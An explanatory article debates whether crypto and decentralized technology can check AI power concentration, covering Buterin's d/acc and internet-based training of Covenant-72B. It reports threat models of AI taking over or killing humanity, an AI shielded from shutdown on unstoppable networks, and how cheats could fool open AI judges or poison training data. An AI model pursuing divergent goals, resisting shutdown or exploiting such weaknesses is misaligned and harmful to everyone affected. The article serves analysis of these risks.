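# Can crypto and decentralized technology counter the concentration of power through AI?

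## The claim, its advocates and its critics

Some technologists and investors argue that blockchains, cryptography and networks without a central owner can keep advanced artificial intelligence from concentrating power. Power is concentrated, in this sense, when a few people, companies or governments can decide for others without effective checks. This worry is also common outside the crypto industry. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) addresses the dominance of a few technology firms over the most advanced models and proposes publicly governed AI as an answer. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for more competition among the companies that provide computing power. Crypto advocates instead propose rules enforced by software on networks that no company or government runs. Critics reply that the power comes from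 chips, models and force, which such software barely affects.

### Four terms

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep under common rules, so that no single operator can rewrite it. Bitcoin, the first, records who owns how much of its currency. Any computer on the network can hold a copy, check each new entry against the rules and reject an entry that breaks them, so a cheat has to overpower the whole network rather than bribe one operator. Ethereum, launched in 2015, also stores small programs that run the same way for everyone. A blockchain's rules can change if enough of the people who run the computers install new software.

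A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. Projects issue tokens to pay participants or to give them votes, commonly one vote per token, and Cambridge Judge Business School reports that a growing number of AI services now use them for pricing, payment and governance. A token can also stand for a collectible: Bankless (2023), a crypto podcast, put one of its interviews on sale as 100 tokens, with a tenth of the proceeds for a research institute. (AI engineers use the same word for the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, which is a different thing altogether.)

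Compute is the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, usually in buildings where fast cables connect them. Running a finished model takes far less compute, and a small model can run on a laptop.

Open weights are a model's learned numbers, published by its developer. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model free of the developer's control, and the developer cannot take it back. But publication does not give users the means to train the next model.

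### Five layers of control

The term "decentralized AI" covers very different things. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association, calls AI fully decentralized only if control over infrastructure, data, models and applications is distributed, and recognizes many mixtures of centralized and decentralized parts. A proposal is therefore easier to assess when it is clear which of these layers it would decentralize.

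| Layer | What its holders can decide | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who gets the hardware at all | A few designers and manufacturers |
| Data centres and training | Who can build a frontier model | Cloud companies and the largest AI labs |
| Models | Who may use a model, at what price and within what limits | The labs, or anyone with a copy if the weights are open |
| Everyday use | Which model answers, what it remembers, what it may do with a user's data and money | Makers of apps, employers, sometimes the users |
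| Law and force | What everybody else in the table may do | Governments |

A few companies dominate the first two layers in the table. Fortune (2026), in an article critical of this concentration, puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips that train most AI, at 85%. Three American cloud companies control 63% of the infrastructure on which most AI runs. The layers also depend on one another. An open-weight model makes the third layer less concentrated but does not change the first two. A government can intervene in every layer, for example by blocking chip exports, closing a data centre or jailing the person who runs a network.

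### What the advocates argue

The most political version of the claim comes from Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase who was also a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. In December 2023, on Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, he predicted that technology would split into three poles, one under American regulation, one under Chinese regulation, and a global one around crypto. He said governments want control over AI and do not care about AI safety. His example was the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. He expected it to grow into a licensing agency for software, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Srinivasan also predicted that people who answer to neither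 Washington nor Beijing would pay for AI that neither controls, and said they might train it in India on films and books without regard to copyright.

This counterweight is a pool of private money. Srinivasan estimated that at a Bitcoin price of a few hundred thousand dollars, between a third and a half of the world's billionaires would come from crypto. They could act as a check on a government, but it is less clear who would limit their own power.

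His second argument is that we should expect a balance of power among combinations of people and machines, with no single dominant system, because many models from many factions have reached similar capabilities. He made it in July 2025 on a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025) and in an essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*. He adds that cryptography also limits AI, which can break a captcha but cannot fake a balance on a blockchain and "provably" cannot solve cryptographic equations. "Provably" is too strong, because nobody has proved that the equations behind today's cryptography are hard. Srinivasan acknowledged in the 2023 podcast that some of this would break down if P equalled NP, that is, if every puzzle whose solution is easy to check were also easy to solve. The balance-of-power argument also has a gap, because it covers only the models, and rival models can depend on one supplier's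 chips.

Srinivasan has invested in the idea. Fortune (2025) lists him among the backers of Pluralis Research, a decentralized AI startup that had raised $7.6 million. "Training large models over the internet" covers what such projects have achieved.

Chris Dixon is concerned with Big Tech more than the state. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, his book *Read Write Own* (2024) argues that a very small group of companies has taken over the internet and that blockchain networks can save the open version. A platform attracts users with generous terms, then changes the terms once they cannot easily leave. Dixon says a blockchain can commit its operators in software not to do this. He runs the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz and was an early investor in Coinbase, according to Penguin's *Chris Dixon*. Karpf, in *Read Write Own, Reviewed*, calls him the single biggest funder of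 blockchain projects.

Ali Yahya, a partner in the same crypto arm, applied the argument to AI in a16z crypto's *AI x crypto*, a podcast from the GPT-4 era. He argued that AI favours central control, strengthens the existing technology giants, rewards whoever gathers the most personal data and floods the world with synthetic media, and that crypto counters each of these tendencies. His most ambitious example is a personal AI that runs on a blockchain for decades, keeps its owner's data private and is controlled by no company, which he called "a very science fiction idea". A more practical example is Gensyn, which was building a marketplace where anyone with a spare GPU could rent it out for training. He left open whether that makes economic sense. The episode opens with a notice that the firm invests in companies it discusses.

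Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), argues that openness can make AGI safer, because a system that many people inspect, teach and use will pick up broader values than one that a company builds to sell advertising or an army builds to fight. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt granted that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI and looked for ways to improve the odds, many of them suited to open projects. In 2017 SingularityNET, the project that Goertzel leads, added a market where AI programs with different owners can use one another's services and payment is in a token. A token sale that December raised about $36 million. The project has produced a marketplace and research software, but no frontier model. Whether wide participation shapes a powerful system's values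 is still a guess.

Emad Mostaque came to decentralized AI from Stability AI, a conventional startup that released the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. He resigned as chief executive in March 2024 and wrote on X that nobody would beat centralized AI with more centralized AI. The company was short of money at the time and several key researchers had just left, so he probably had other reasons for resigning besides principle. His next venture, Intelligent Internet, has released open software and small models and has proposed its own currency. Stable Diffusion, which didn't need a blockchain, did more to spread control over AI than anything he has made since.

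Illia Polosukhin co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper behind today's language models. He later co-founded NEAR, a blockchain with its own token, and since 2024 he has campaigned for "user-owned AI". He argues that a company's AI assistant will end up serving the company's revenue, so users should own their data and run models where no host can read that data. NEAR now offers a chat service that runs open-weight models inside trusted hardware, meaning chips with a sealed area for private computation. The service addresses everyday use of AI, but it still depends on other labs for its models and on Intel and Nvidia for its chips.

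### Two different fears

Most of these arguments address the fear that an AI will obey its owner and make that owner too powerful. Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an interview released on 20 February and also sold as tokens, presented its hosts with a different fear. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told them that nobody knows how to control what goals a powerful AI ends up with. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans invented condoms, and training may likewise produce an AI whose goals differ from what it was trained for. If that AI can also outthink all of humanity, he expects it to kill everyone, no matter who built it.

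Ryan Sean Adams, one of the Bankless hosts, asked whether many good AIs could fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky answered that there are no good ones, because nobody knows how to make them. Adams had planned to end with crypto but said that it now felt pointless. He had no obvious motive to say so, since Bankless discloses that its writers hold crypto assets.

Remedies for an AI monopoly conflict with remedies for an AI that nobody controls. Spreading ownership helps against a monopoly, but it also means more attempts to build AI, and the most careless attempt may determine the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down the large GPU clusters, which only very strong states could enforce worldwide. He also warned that somebody could copy a carefully limited AI and remove the limits, which open weights would let them do without stealing it.

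Srinivasan addressed this second fear in the 2023 podcast. He argued that an AI needs people, who can turn it off, because it cannot dig ore or build data centres without large numbers of robots. He also conjectured that open weights improve safety, because anyone who can inspect a model can search for inputs that break it. But his off switch relies on central control, since it depends on Apple, Google and Microsoft being able to kill a rogue program by pushing an update to a billion devices. He added that Bitcoin is the closest thing to a program that nobody can turn off, and that it survives because millions of people keep it going. The resistance to shutdown that protects a network from governments would also protect an AI that ran on it. Nathan Labenz, the host, objected more broadly that the analysis assumes AI remains a fairly normal technology, and that it probably fails if systems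 come to do whole jobs better and faster than people.

### The case against

Molly White, a software engineer who documents crypto's failures, reviewed Dixon's book in early 2024. In Citation Needed's *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, she complains that fifteen years of blockchains have brought speculation that enriched a few at the expense of many, and that Dixon does not name one project that provides a non-speculative service at any scale. She also disputes his mechanism, because a blockchain's code can change and regularly does. Dixon's answer, that the community has to agree, assumes that nobody gains control of the community.

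White's most useful example is Helium, a wireless network backed by Andreessen Horowitz, because its design resembles that of networks now trying to supply AI compute. Helium paid strangers in tokens to buy and run equipment, in this case small radio hotspots. White puts its usage fees at around $1,150 a month, when the company was valued at $1.2 billion, and cites accusations that executives hoarded the token. Fortune (2023) also mentions evidence of spoofing. The fees date from before Helium's turn to mobile phone service, so they don't show how the network is doing today, but they do suggest that a token can attract a lot of hardware long before there is much demand for it.

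Token ownership can itself be concentrated, and where votes are allocated by tokens, the largest holders have the most say. Fortune (2024) reported that wealthy investors, including Barry Silbert and Olaf Carlson-Wee, had been buying up the token of Bittensor, a network that rewards people for contributing AI services. This does not prove that they control the network, but votes that can be bought are a weak safeguard against control by the wealthy. Mafrur (2025) reviewed the leading projects in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens: The Illusion of Decentralized AI?*, a title that questions whether they are decentralized.

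David Gerard, author of *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, sees AI as crypto's successor as a sales pitch. In April 2024 Gerard, who says he holds no crypto, likened a fake AI company to the coin offerings of an earlier boom, and in February 2026 he wrote that "AI is still Crypto 2". The trade publication CoinDesk (2025) partly agreed. It acknowledged that crypto had struggled to find mainstream uses beyond speculation and gambling, and repeated the industry's joke that anyone in crypto should pivot to AI. Crypto had been the more fashionable of the two a few years earlier. In the third quarter of 2021, young Web3 and crypto-finance startups drew more investment than young AI companies, according to Vanian (2022) in *Some venture capitalists are shifting their focus and funds away from A.I*.

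CoinDesk disagrees with Gerard about AI itself, crediting it with real gains in productivity. So the history of crypto fashions explains why AI tokens appear when they do, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular tool works.

### The advocates' best reply

Christian Catalini helped to create Libra, the digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019 and later abandoned. In *Intelligence wants to be free*, he concedes that early crypto, Libra included, mistook faith in decentralization for an argument for it. He maintains that open networks win in the end, but never in the same format as the centralized product. Linux, the free operating system, did not win on the desktop but succeeded later in the cloud. He therefore thinks decentralized AI should build on open models, which he believes are not far behind, rather than imitate the big labs. It should add what the labs lack: a firm's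 own expertise, specialized data and ways of checking a model's output.

This argument is better than Dixon's, but Linux is an awkward example for it. Linux became dominant in the cloud, but control still became concentrated in the data centres, and three companies control most of the cloud on which AI runs.

Another reply is that blockchains have had useful by-products. Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer who advises a16z crypto, recalled on its podcast that a decade earlier people considered zero-knowledge proofs very theoretical. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Demand from blockchains made these proofs practical, and they work whatever the price of any token (see "Cryptographic identity, payments and verification"). Dixon can also point to stablecoins, tokens that track a currency such as the dollar, which come up as a viable application in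 Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*. In *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, Werdmuller (2024), who applauded White's review, still credits the blockchain community with bringing identity into the browser.

### A map from October 2026

The most recent survey, *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), is by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, who favour decentralization. It draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives, three case studies written by builders, and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. Vance-Law and Bligen conclude that concentration need not be the final outcome. They find that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist in every other area.

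The concession deserves more weight than the rest because it goes against the authors' sympathies. The claim that "working systems exist" is modest, since a system can work and still have few users. Interviews with builders are a good way to learn what people have built, but not how much it matters. Alex Chalmers, whom Belshaw quotes at length in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, has no attachment to crypto but makes nearly the same distinction. Chalmers argues that no arrangement for the use of AI can undo the concentration in its production, but that professional bodies, universities and open-source communities can make the labs accountable to many different groups.

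Vance-Law and Bligen add that the alternatives do not need to match frontier models. That is plausible for a hospital that wants a private model for its records, but much less so for a country that wants a say in what the leading labs build next. They also find that most of the alternatives fall outside the safety debate over a few frontier systems, which leaves Yudkowsky's fear unaddressed.

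## Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, calls his programme for limiting concentrated power d/acc. It depends less on blockchains than most proposals from the crypto world. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential, and "acc" comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology, AI included, should advance as fast as possible. Buterin wants to speed up the technologies that protect people and work without a central controller. He set out the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023), days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. In Buterin's view, five unaccountable people had made a momentous decision based on secret information.

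### Why build defence first

Buterin agrees with the accelerationists that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it is harmful. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone will not lead to the right direction. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and funding.

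Buterin worries about AI partly because it might kill everyone and partly because it removes old limits on rulers. An emperor could not watch every village, and he needed officials and soldiers, who sometimes refused orders. In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. He fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country, with robots replacing the soldiers.

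Many plans for dealing with such dangers give a small group enormous power and hope that it behaves well. Buterin focuses instead on the balance between attack and defence. Where defence is easy, fewer people die in conflicts, and communities can govern themselves without a strong protector. His main example is Switzerland, where mountains helped a very decentralized state survive. This is weak evidence, since flat Denmark is free and mountainous Afghanistan is not, and Buterin himself gives Swiss political strategy much of the credit.

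His experience with Gitcoin, a crypto platform that funds public goods, supports the argument better. Gitcoin used quadratic funding, which sets a project's ideal funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred gifts of $1 count for $10,000, while a single gift of $100 counts for $100, so broad support matters more than wealth. The formula could not account for a project being harmful. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated it. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to punish harm than to reward good work. Defensive technology reduces how much they need to punish. Secure software reduces the need to hunt down every hacker, and fast vaccines reduce the need to restrict people's movements.

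The idea of favouring protective technologies predates d/acc. Effective altruists call it differential technology development, and Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

### Four kinds of defence

*My techno-optimism* covers a wide range of technologies, and most of them have nothing to do with crypto.

| Kind of defence | Examples | Part played by blockchains |
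|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Local supplies of essentials, satellite internet in wartime, settlements on other planets | None |
| Biological | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, open-source vaccines | None, though crypto money pays for some of the work |
| Cyber | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, replacements for passwords | Payments and shared records without a central operator |
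| Information | Notes that correct misleading posts, prediction markets, scam warnings | Some prediction markets run on them, and crypto wallets can warn of scams |

Buterin tells blockchain advocates that their technology is one tool among many. In biology, crypto has so far contributed money. A windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke currency, funded two organizations in 2021, CryptoRelief and Balvi. Balvi funds work on airborne disease and requires its projects to be open source. The aim is for the world to be able to detect a new pandemic and distribute a locally made vaccine, perhaps as a nasal spray, within a month.

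Buterin admits that the line between defensive and offensive technology is blurred and can shift over time. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that investment by both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. A program that finds software flaws helps attackers while flaws are plentiful, but it helps defenders once they have found and fixed nearly all of them. So it may be impossible to label such a tool "defensive" permanently. D/acc is most convincing for technologies like air filters, which are much more likely to remain defensive.

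### AI inside crypto applications

In *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* (January 2024), Buterin distinguished four roles in which AI could be useful within crypto. AI can be a player, such as a bot that trades in a prediction market. It can be an interface, such as a wallet assistant that explains a transaction before the user signs it. It can set the rules, for example as a judge whose verdict releases money from a contract. Or it can be the objective, when a network exists to produce and run an AI that its participants control together.

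Buterin thought AI was most promising as a player or an interface, and urged great caution about using it as a rule-maker. If an AI judge's weights are open, a cheat can run a copy at home, try thousands of false claims until one fools it, and submit that one. If the weights are secret, nobody can tell whether the judge is honest. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden model produced a verdict, but the proof takes a lot of extra computation, and a cheat can still learn the model's weaknesses by asking it many questions. An AI that a network builds for itself has the same problem, and contributors can also slip bad data into its training. Yet these are the two roles in which a blockchain might spread control over the AI, since a trading bot or a wallet assistant leaves its supplier as powerful as before.

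### The dispute with e/acc

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the chip company Extropic, co-founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. He argues from thermodynamics that life and civilization grow by finding ways to use more energy, and he distrusts attempts to steer that growth from above. He suspects that AI safety rules will become a pretext for central control. Buterin calls d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc, but he is uneasy about e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons. He thinks that enthusiasm makes sense only if the dominant military power will reliably be one of the good guys.

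The two men debated on a16z crypto's podcast in 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), they discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and how open source affects who benefits from it. Both favour open source and fear monopoly, so they disagree mainly about whether competition alone keeps power dispersed.

Buterin has some evidence that a balance among competitors doesn't last without deliberate effort. More than 70% of the computers that secure Ethereum once ran the same program, Prysm, so a single bug could have endangered the network. Prysm's share fell below 45%, but only because people in the community worked to promote the alternatives. Buterin therefore doubts that Srinivasan's balance among many AIs would last. He expects a balance among superintelligent systems to be even less stable, since the strongest might improve itself and get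 further ahead.

Verdon's objection to steering technology still applies to d/acc, because somebody has to decide which technologies count as defensive. Buterin would rely first on funding and culture, but he accepts government intervention if those fail. That would give the decision to one of the institutions whose power he wants to limit.

### Can defence keep pace with superintelligence?

Buterin does not claim that better filters and safer software would contain an AI far more capable than humans. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, he said that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, a system twice as powerful as its rival stays twice as powerful, but if the growth rate itself rises, the ratio widens. In the worst case he described, someone discovers a sudden leap in capability, uses it to find all the other leaps first,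 and takes over.

Yudkowsky's fear, described in the previous section, is a version of the worst case. A defender has to cover every weakness, while an AI that outthinks humanity needs to find only one that nobody has thought of. Buterin has replied that an attacker's advantage in one field need not be fatal. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticizes *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which an AI wipes out humanity with engineered diseases. He objects that the scenario gives the AI extraordinary new weapons but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are today, even though people would also have powerful AI and could use it to detect and block a pathogen.

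This is a good answer if the defenders' AI is trustworthy and only slightly weaker than the attacker's, but much less so if the most capable AI is the attacker or already runs the defences. Physical protection also takes time, because someone has to install the filters in buildings.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI from a rationalist viewpoint, reported in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that in December 2026 US security agencies and a group of companies including Google, Apple and Anthropic were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to resist quantum computers. He took this as a warning that AI will gain abilities that nobody had listed in advance, and added that some consequences could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. This is an argument for the lead that Buterin wants to shrink. However, the replacement codes already existed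 because cryptographers had spent years developing and testing them in public. d/acc recommends preparing defences before an emergency in this way, although much of the world had yet to install the new codes.

Buterin's long-term answer to superintelligence is more radical. He suggests that humans merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps later by uploading their minds, because he expects that someone will eventually build superintelligence and that people using ordinary tools will not keep up. He would like an open-source movement to lead this work, since a company that could read and write to people's minds would have frightening power. These technologies are too far off to counter the power of today's leading AI companies.

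### How a lead compounds

In *Balance of power* (December 2025), Buterin turned from attack and defence to economics. An organization with twice a rival's resources can often make more than twice the progress, so in his example it has 2.02 times as much after a year. Such leaders used to be held back because large organizations were clumsy and their knowledge leaked as staff changed jobs and competitors copied products. Automation now makes size easier to manage, and companies can sell the use of a product while keeping control of it. For example, the customer of a closed AI model receives only its answers, whereas a factory owner who bought a steam engine could take it apart.

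The advantage Buterin describes does little harm at first. Its later effect depends on whether it stays at 1% a year or grows with the leader's lead. To model a growing advantage, suppose that each side's resources next year are proportional to this year's resources raised to a fixed power. For the ratio between the two sides to grow from 2 to 2.02 in a year, that power must be about 1.0144, and the ratio is raised to the same power every year after that.

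| Years from now | Ratio if the advantage stays at 1% a year | Ratio if the advantage grows with the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 2.21 | 2.22 |
| 50 | 3.29 | 4.11 |
| 100 | 5.41 | 17.9 |

Over a decade the two versions barely differ, and a small leak of knowledge to the weaker side would offset either one, so spreading knowledge is an attractive remedy. But if AI compresses a century of progress into a few years, the outcome in the last row could arrive before any law has had time to work.

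Buterin's first remedy is for governments to mandate diffusion. He cites the European Union's common charging port and bans on non-compete agreements, and he suggests taxing products more heavily the more proprietary they are. He also wants outsiders to build products that interoperate with a dominant service without needing its owner's permission. For instance, an independent app could rank a user's social media feed differently.

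Both remedies need favourable laws but not a blockchain. A government that sees its AI companies as a strategic asset may prefer to keep their knowledge within the country. Interoperability would help users switch between AI assistants, but it would not help competitors get chips. Diffusion also gives more people dangerous abilities. Buterin's response is again d/acc, since powerful technology is safer to spread in a world with strong defences.

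### Plurality and the limits of individualism

Buterin's third remedy is to help people cooperate across their differences, so that many small groups can act with the strength of a large one. He takes this idea from Glen Weyl, an economist who worked with him on quadratic funding, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Weyl and Tang call it Plurality and published a book of that name in 2024.

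Weyl and Tang see people as members of many overlapping groups, such as families, towns, professions and faiths, and want technology to strengthen the ties within and between these groups. Much of crypto instead sees society as individuals who each have a wallet, own property, make contracts and leave any community that no longer suits them. Weyl and Tang oppose this individualism, and they are equally opposed to letting experts with powerful AI run everything.

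Carbonvote, one tool Ethereum's users had for contentious decisions in 2016 and 2017, weighted votes by holdings of the currency, so a few rich owners dominated the result. Taiwan has instead used Polis, which groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements and looks for statements that opposing groups both support. Buterin proposes that Ethereum combine holdings of the currency with several signs of membership, such as attending events and contributing to the software.

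These tools could help a community, or a government willing to listen, make better decisions about AI, but they provide no leverage over a company that ignores those decisions.

### The argument over racing to a lead

Buterin has joined a more direct dispute over who should build superintelligence. In 2023 he ran nine polls on social media asking his followers whether they would rather have a single body monopolize advanced AI for a decade or have it delayed ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The result held whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, though his followers are not a random sample. In March 2026 he broke with the campaigning of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit to which he had given a fortune in Shiba Inu coins. In November he still publicly supported a slowdown.

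That month he also answered the essayist Scott Alexander, whose *Against SURA* criticizes the view that safety-minded AI companies must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness" even if their competitors carry on. As Alexander defines it, this view also holds that individual employees should quit and individual countries should restrict AI, whatever others do (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

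Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he thinks a global pause is unlikely, and that in many of the futures that turn out well, careful companies stayed ahead and used their lead to make AI safe. He calls this fallback Plan C. He argues that if only the careful companies stopped, they would leave AI development to the careless ones. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply to Buterin, in which he says that he opposes war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally.

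In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), for which he claims only "medium confidence", Buterin objects that Plan C is functionally the same as the cruder demand that America win the AI race. Both assume that we are the good guys and must therefore get there first. In an old essay, Alexander had praised logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right, and contrasted it with violence, which works equally well for anyone. Buterin uses this distinction against him, arguing that racing for power is also open to anyone who feels sure of being good. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also worries that several labs might adopt the plan at once and each treat the others' progress as a threat. Even if one of them succeeded, Buterin sees no enforceable promise that people outside its home country would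 share the gains.

Alexander's Ukrainian analogy works only if the careful side's weapon doesn't endanger the careful side. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, offers an analogy in which it does. In his analogy, drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them. Which analogy fits better depends on how likely a careful lab is to lose control of its AI or abuse it, which can't be determined from the analogies themselves.

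*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a middle course in which a company stops its frontier research, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would avoid giving up frontier research permanently, and it would test whether competitors are willing to pause. Mowshowitz criticizes Alexander's post but agrees with him that a global pause is the best outcome and that extreme unilateral stopping could damage the fallback.

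Buterin's argument is stronger on the concentration of power. Plan C might reduce the risk of extinction, but if it works, a few companies will have a superintelligence and everyone else will depend on their good intentions.

### Open weights or split weights

Buterin sympathizes with the labs in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights. American critics accuse some of these labs of "distillation attacks", meaning training on the outputs of stronger American models, but he finds it hard to take the label seriously. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that open weights reduce the advantage of closed labs and give more people access to defensive tools. Open models reduce that advantage only while they stay reasonably close to the frontier (see "Training large models over the internet").

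According to EconoTimes, Buterin also suggests a "transparent sandbox" for people who fear what attackers could do with open weights. A model's weights would be physically split across jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control the complete set. In principle, each country could hold the weights for one stage of the model's calculations and pass its intermediate results to the next country. Any of them could halt the model by refusing to take part.

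The split would have to begin during training, or whoever trained the model could keep a full copy. Sending results between countries would slow every answer. A partner that could halt the model over a safety concern could also halt it to win a trade dispute. The scheme would limit the power of the labs and individual governments more directly than anything else in d/acc, but both would first have to agree to it.

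## Training large models over the internet

Open weights still leave the training of new models to whoever owns a large data centre. Decentralized training tries to remove the need for one by training a single model on many independently owned computers connected only by the internet. Two groups did this in 2026, with models of 72 billion and 8.6 billion parameters (the individual weights). Both runs worked, but they were tiny by the standards of the leading labs.

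### Why the chips usually sit together

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, then adjusts it slightly. When many chips share the work, each processes different texts, and they must combine their results before the next step. Each chip's result contains one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model.

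Dedicated cables in a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at home upload speeds, a single exchange for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days, and the whole training would take 5,000 years.

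The remedy is to communicate less often and send less data each time. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that participants could train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss in the model's quality. Several later projects build on their method, DiLoCo.

### One round of Covenant-72B

The larger of the two runs produced Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a cycle that the participants repeated thousands of times:

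1. Everyone starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone for 30 steps on an assigned share of the text, which takes about 20 minutes.
2. Each participant subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference is its update.
3. It compresses the update by cutting it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeping the 64 largest in each block and rounding those to two bits. It saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small but persistent changes get through eventually.
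4. Everyone downloads the selected updates, averages them and subtracts the average from the old model. All participants now hold the same new model.

Compression makes each block about 146 times smaller. An uncompressed block holds 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, or 131,072 bits. A compressed block keeps 64 of those numbers and uses 12 bits for each one's position and 2 for its value, or 896 bits in total. Communication took 70 seconds a round, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. When the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet in 2024, the chips were computing about 82% of the time.

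Training copies of a model separately uses compute less efficiently, because the copies diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI notes that with DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight is as harmful as dividing the compute by 1.5. A naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of a data centre to get the same result.

### What the blockchain adds

A company can trust its own machines, but when strangers supply the computing power, it has to expect that some people will skip work or sabotage the training. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, therefore used the Bittensor network, whose blockchain recorded the participants and handled their rewards. Anyone could register without Covenant AI's permission.

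A scoring system called Gauntlet selected which participants' updates went into the model. For a sample of the participants, it measured the model's error on a small amount of text before and after applying each participant's update. If an update helped more with other text than with the text Gauntlet had assigned to that participant, it got a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. Gauntlet also rescaled the updates so that a very large one could not outweigh the rest. On average, about 24 participants were active in each round, and 17 got their updates into the model.

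The blockchain is useful here for one narrow purpose, paying strangers in any country without a contract. Averaging the updates would work just as well without it. The updates travelled through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company. Anyone could join the run in principle, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 participants over the whole run, with no more than 20 contributing at once.

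### How good was the model?

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centres: K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens of text in training | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
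| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

The scores are close, although Covenant-72B was trained on less text. The team separately trained it further as a chatbot, and that version scored 63.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's chat version and 52.2% for LLaMA's.

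This is good evidence that training over the internet does not ruin a model, but weaker evidence that the model lost no quality, because the three models were trained on different text and Covenant-72B finished its training on text rich in instructions, code and mathematics. A fair test would compare it with the same model trained on the same text in a data centre. Either way, matching a model from 2023 did not threaten the leading labs of 2026.

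### Gaming cards instead of servers

Every participant in the Covenant run had to hold the entire model, which is why they needed expensive chips. Pluralis Research, the startup that Srinivasan backs, instead divides the model among the participants. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the startup's system trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of text.

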